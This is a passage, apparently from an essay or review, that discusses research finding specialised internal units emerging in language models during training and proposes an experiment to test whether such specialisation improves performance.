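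The research counts against their claim that specialised structure must come before learning. In these networks, a general procedure produced specialised parts as it learned. Zhou and colleagues found such parts in one model after 20 billion tokens, and the ranking of its units by importance then changed a great deal over the rest of training. The remaining help came mostly from the data, since people had already created separate languages, programming and arithmetic for other purposes.

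It is less clear whether a capable learner needs specialised parts. Han and colleagues suggest that separate units keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the network runs and while it learns. This is plausible and would explain why six models ended up with similar divisions. Their experiments show that the models use these units, but not that a model without such divisions would do worse. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, force one to use the same units for all four areas, and compare the results.
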